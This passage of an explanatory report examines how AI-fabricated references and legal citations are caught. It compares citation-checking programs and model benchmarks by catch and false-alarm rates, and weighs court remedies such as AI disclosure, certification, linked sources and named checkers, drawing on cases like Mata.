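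One false reference in a sample is a good reason to check all the others, but a clean sample is only weak evidence that the rest are sound. If three of a report's 140 references are false, a reviewer would need to check 88 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It may be better to spend two minutes per reference confirming that every source exists, which takes 4 hours 40 minutes, and to check whether sources support the claims only for those behind the main recommendations. Sampling is harder to justify for a court brief, which usually has fewer citations and where one invented case can bring a sanction.

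### How well does software check references?

Several free programs automate the existence check. *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, presents one that searches three scholarly databases within seconds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such programs on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references were invented or had other problems, such as a wrong title or DOI.

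| Program | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change. But every program flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Some programs misread the PDF, and others searched databases that lacked the cited work. Badalova and Mayr advise checking every flag by hand. They also warn against using AI-text detectors to check references, because those don't look references up.

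False alarms are a bigger problem when few references are false. If 20 of 1,000 references were false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 158 others at the rates in *HALLMARK*, so only one flag in ten would be right. A false alarm can also do harm because it effectively accuses a named author.

Letting a model search databases did not solve this. GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references when it could look them up, but it also rejected 48% of the real ones, often because a single database lacked the paper. *HALLMARK* reports better results from running its own program first and passing only the unclear references to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. However, the program was developed alongside the test, and *HALLMARK* treats the result as a best case.

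Even a program that raises many false alarms can save work. If RefChecker's error rates held for the 140-reference report with three false references, it would flag about 72 references, probably including all three false ones. A person would then have to look up about 72 references instead of 140, and would probably find more of the false ones than by checking a random sample of the same size.

### How well does software check legal citations?

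Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. In half of the excerpts, they planted five kinds of error found in real filings: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They also added 300 descriptions of holdings written by language models, 42 of which were correct.

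With search tools, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, compared with 58% without them. But only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a commercial AI agent running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were right.

Most of the models that could search found over 80% of the nonexistent cases. Wrong page numbers were harder to catch, and GPT-5 found only 53% of them. Many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbers, so a better model alone won't fix this. Gaps in the free databases also caused false alarms. GPT-5 flagged as false a quarter of the test's 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

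Real briefs may be harder to check than these excerpts, half of which had no more than two citations. Even on these excerpts, GPT-5 sometimes ran out of its allotted 30 steps. But the software found more than ten slips that the lawyers who wrote the original briefs had missed.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested the support check separately with a benchmark called PARCEL. They used AI to write 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the summaries lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. A quarter of the claims were supported, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something the decision didn't mention. Seven models had to classify each claim, given the full text of the decision.

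The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had also selected the real examples that the claims imitated, which may have helped. Across all seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted were accepted as supported, compared with 15.4% of those it didn't mention. Unmentioned claims are probably harder because the model has to detect that something is missing. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly half of them.

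Some of these mistakes might be harmless. One claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene" of an accident, while the decision identified that offense only by its statute number. The benchmark counts the claim as unsupported, but a lawyer might accept it.

Only eight claims fooled all seven models, so a second model may catch what the first one misses. In a related test, Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting one model's answer only when a different type of model agreed, though a person had to review the disagreements.

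Commercial checkers are harder to judge because none of the tests above covered those sold by Charlotin, GPTZero and Filevine. All three sellers benefit when people worry about false citations. A buyer could try a checker on a brief whose errors a court has already listed, then on one known to be sound.

### Rules that make people check

Courts and clients can also change their procedures so that somebody has to check. Five remedies would have helped in different cases.

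| Remedy | Failure it might have stopped | Failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | *Lacey*, where K&L Gates didn't know that AI had produced the outline | The Texas filing whose lawyer didn't know his clerk had used AI |
| Certification that someone read the sources | *Mata*, where Peter LoDuca signed without opening the cases | Steven Feldman's briefs, since he gave the judge few true answers |
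| Links or copies | *Withers*, with six invented cases | The false quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real case |
| Named checker | South Africa's AI policy, which passed several offices without anyone catching the invented sources | Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, which got through a citation review |
| Earlier cut-off for references | Deloitte's Australian report, where staff ran citations through AI at the end | *Mata*, where the research was false from the start |

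**AI disclosure** depends on people admitting they used AI. Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration since late 2023. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one (CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*). Many of the filings may not have involved AI, but Crampton also said that more than half the audience at legal conferences raise their hands when asked if they use it (Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). In *Hussein v Canada*, a lawyer disclosed the use of AI only after four directions from the court, and later had to pay C$100 personally (Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*).

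People may not disclose AI use because they expect a judge to hold it against them. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, recommends that courts promise not to. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an English consultation paper, points out that a declaration from a self-represented litigant could at least warn the judge, but the Council doesn't want to discourage these litigants from using what may be their only help.

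**Certification** has the opposite problem, because almost everyone will sign. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, argues in the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) that court orders requiring it merely repeat Rule 11 and "change paperwork, not practice". He notes that false citations kept increasing after at least 300 judges had adopted AI orders, although AI use was also growing. The Texas Lawbook reported that critics of a proposed Fifth Circuit certificate also feared side disputes over the certificate.

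A certificate that asks for details is harder to sign without thinking. According to Yeary (2026), one federal judge in New York requires filers to describe the steps they took to verify AI-generated authorities. LoDuca could not have honestly described any such steps.

Self-represented litigants may sign filings in good faith without knowing how to check the citations. Macintosh Zheng praises Canada's Social Security Tribunal for telling people to search legal databases and warning them that a case they can't find may not exist. This advice works well in Canada, where a free website, CanLII, carries judgments from all the country's courts. Liu and colleagues note that the United States has nothing as complete.

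Requiring **links or copies** makes the filer produce the source. Roberts wants lawyers to link every authority to an official website or established database. Ryan Walter goes further in the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), proposing that lawyers file a copy of every case and that the court's computer reject any brief with a copy missing. In *Mata*, ChatGPT supplied the text of invented cases, which contradicts Walter's argument that an invented case could never pass because it has no text. A link to a trusted database is safer, provided somebody checks that it leads to the right case. One false reference in Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland linked to a different article in a real journal.

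Roberts and Walter both say the extra work is small because lawyers should be opening the cases anyway. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports that lawyers disagree about requiring links. Roberts would exempt self-represented litigants unless a judge orders otherwise. That spares people who can't afford a database, but it leaves out the group behind most known American cases of fabricated citations.

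**A named checker** makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else did the work. The Civil Justice Council proposes something close to this for pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case. It sees no need for an AI declaration if the pleading names the lawyer responsible. But LoDuca's name was on the *Mata* brief, and the invented citations still got through. The named person also needs a specific task, such as opening every source and recording where they found it. A consulting firm can pay a junior employee to do this, but a lawyer working alone has to hire someone or check their own work. A self-represented litigant may have nobody to ask.

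**An earlier cut-off** means nobody adds or reformats a source after a set point unless someone checks it again. No court or client in the cases described here is known to have had such a rule. The rule would also have helped in *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Noland*, where late changes escaped review. It is less practical when a brief is due in three days or a court issues an important ruling the night before a deadline. Writers can get much of the benefit by comparing the checked draft with the final one in a word processor, then looking up every citation that changed. This costs almost nothing, even for someone without a lawyer.
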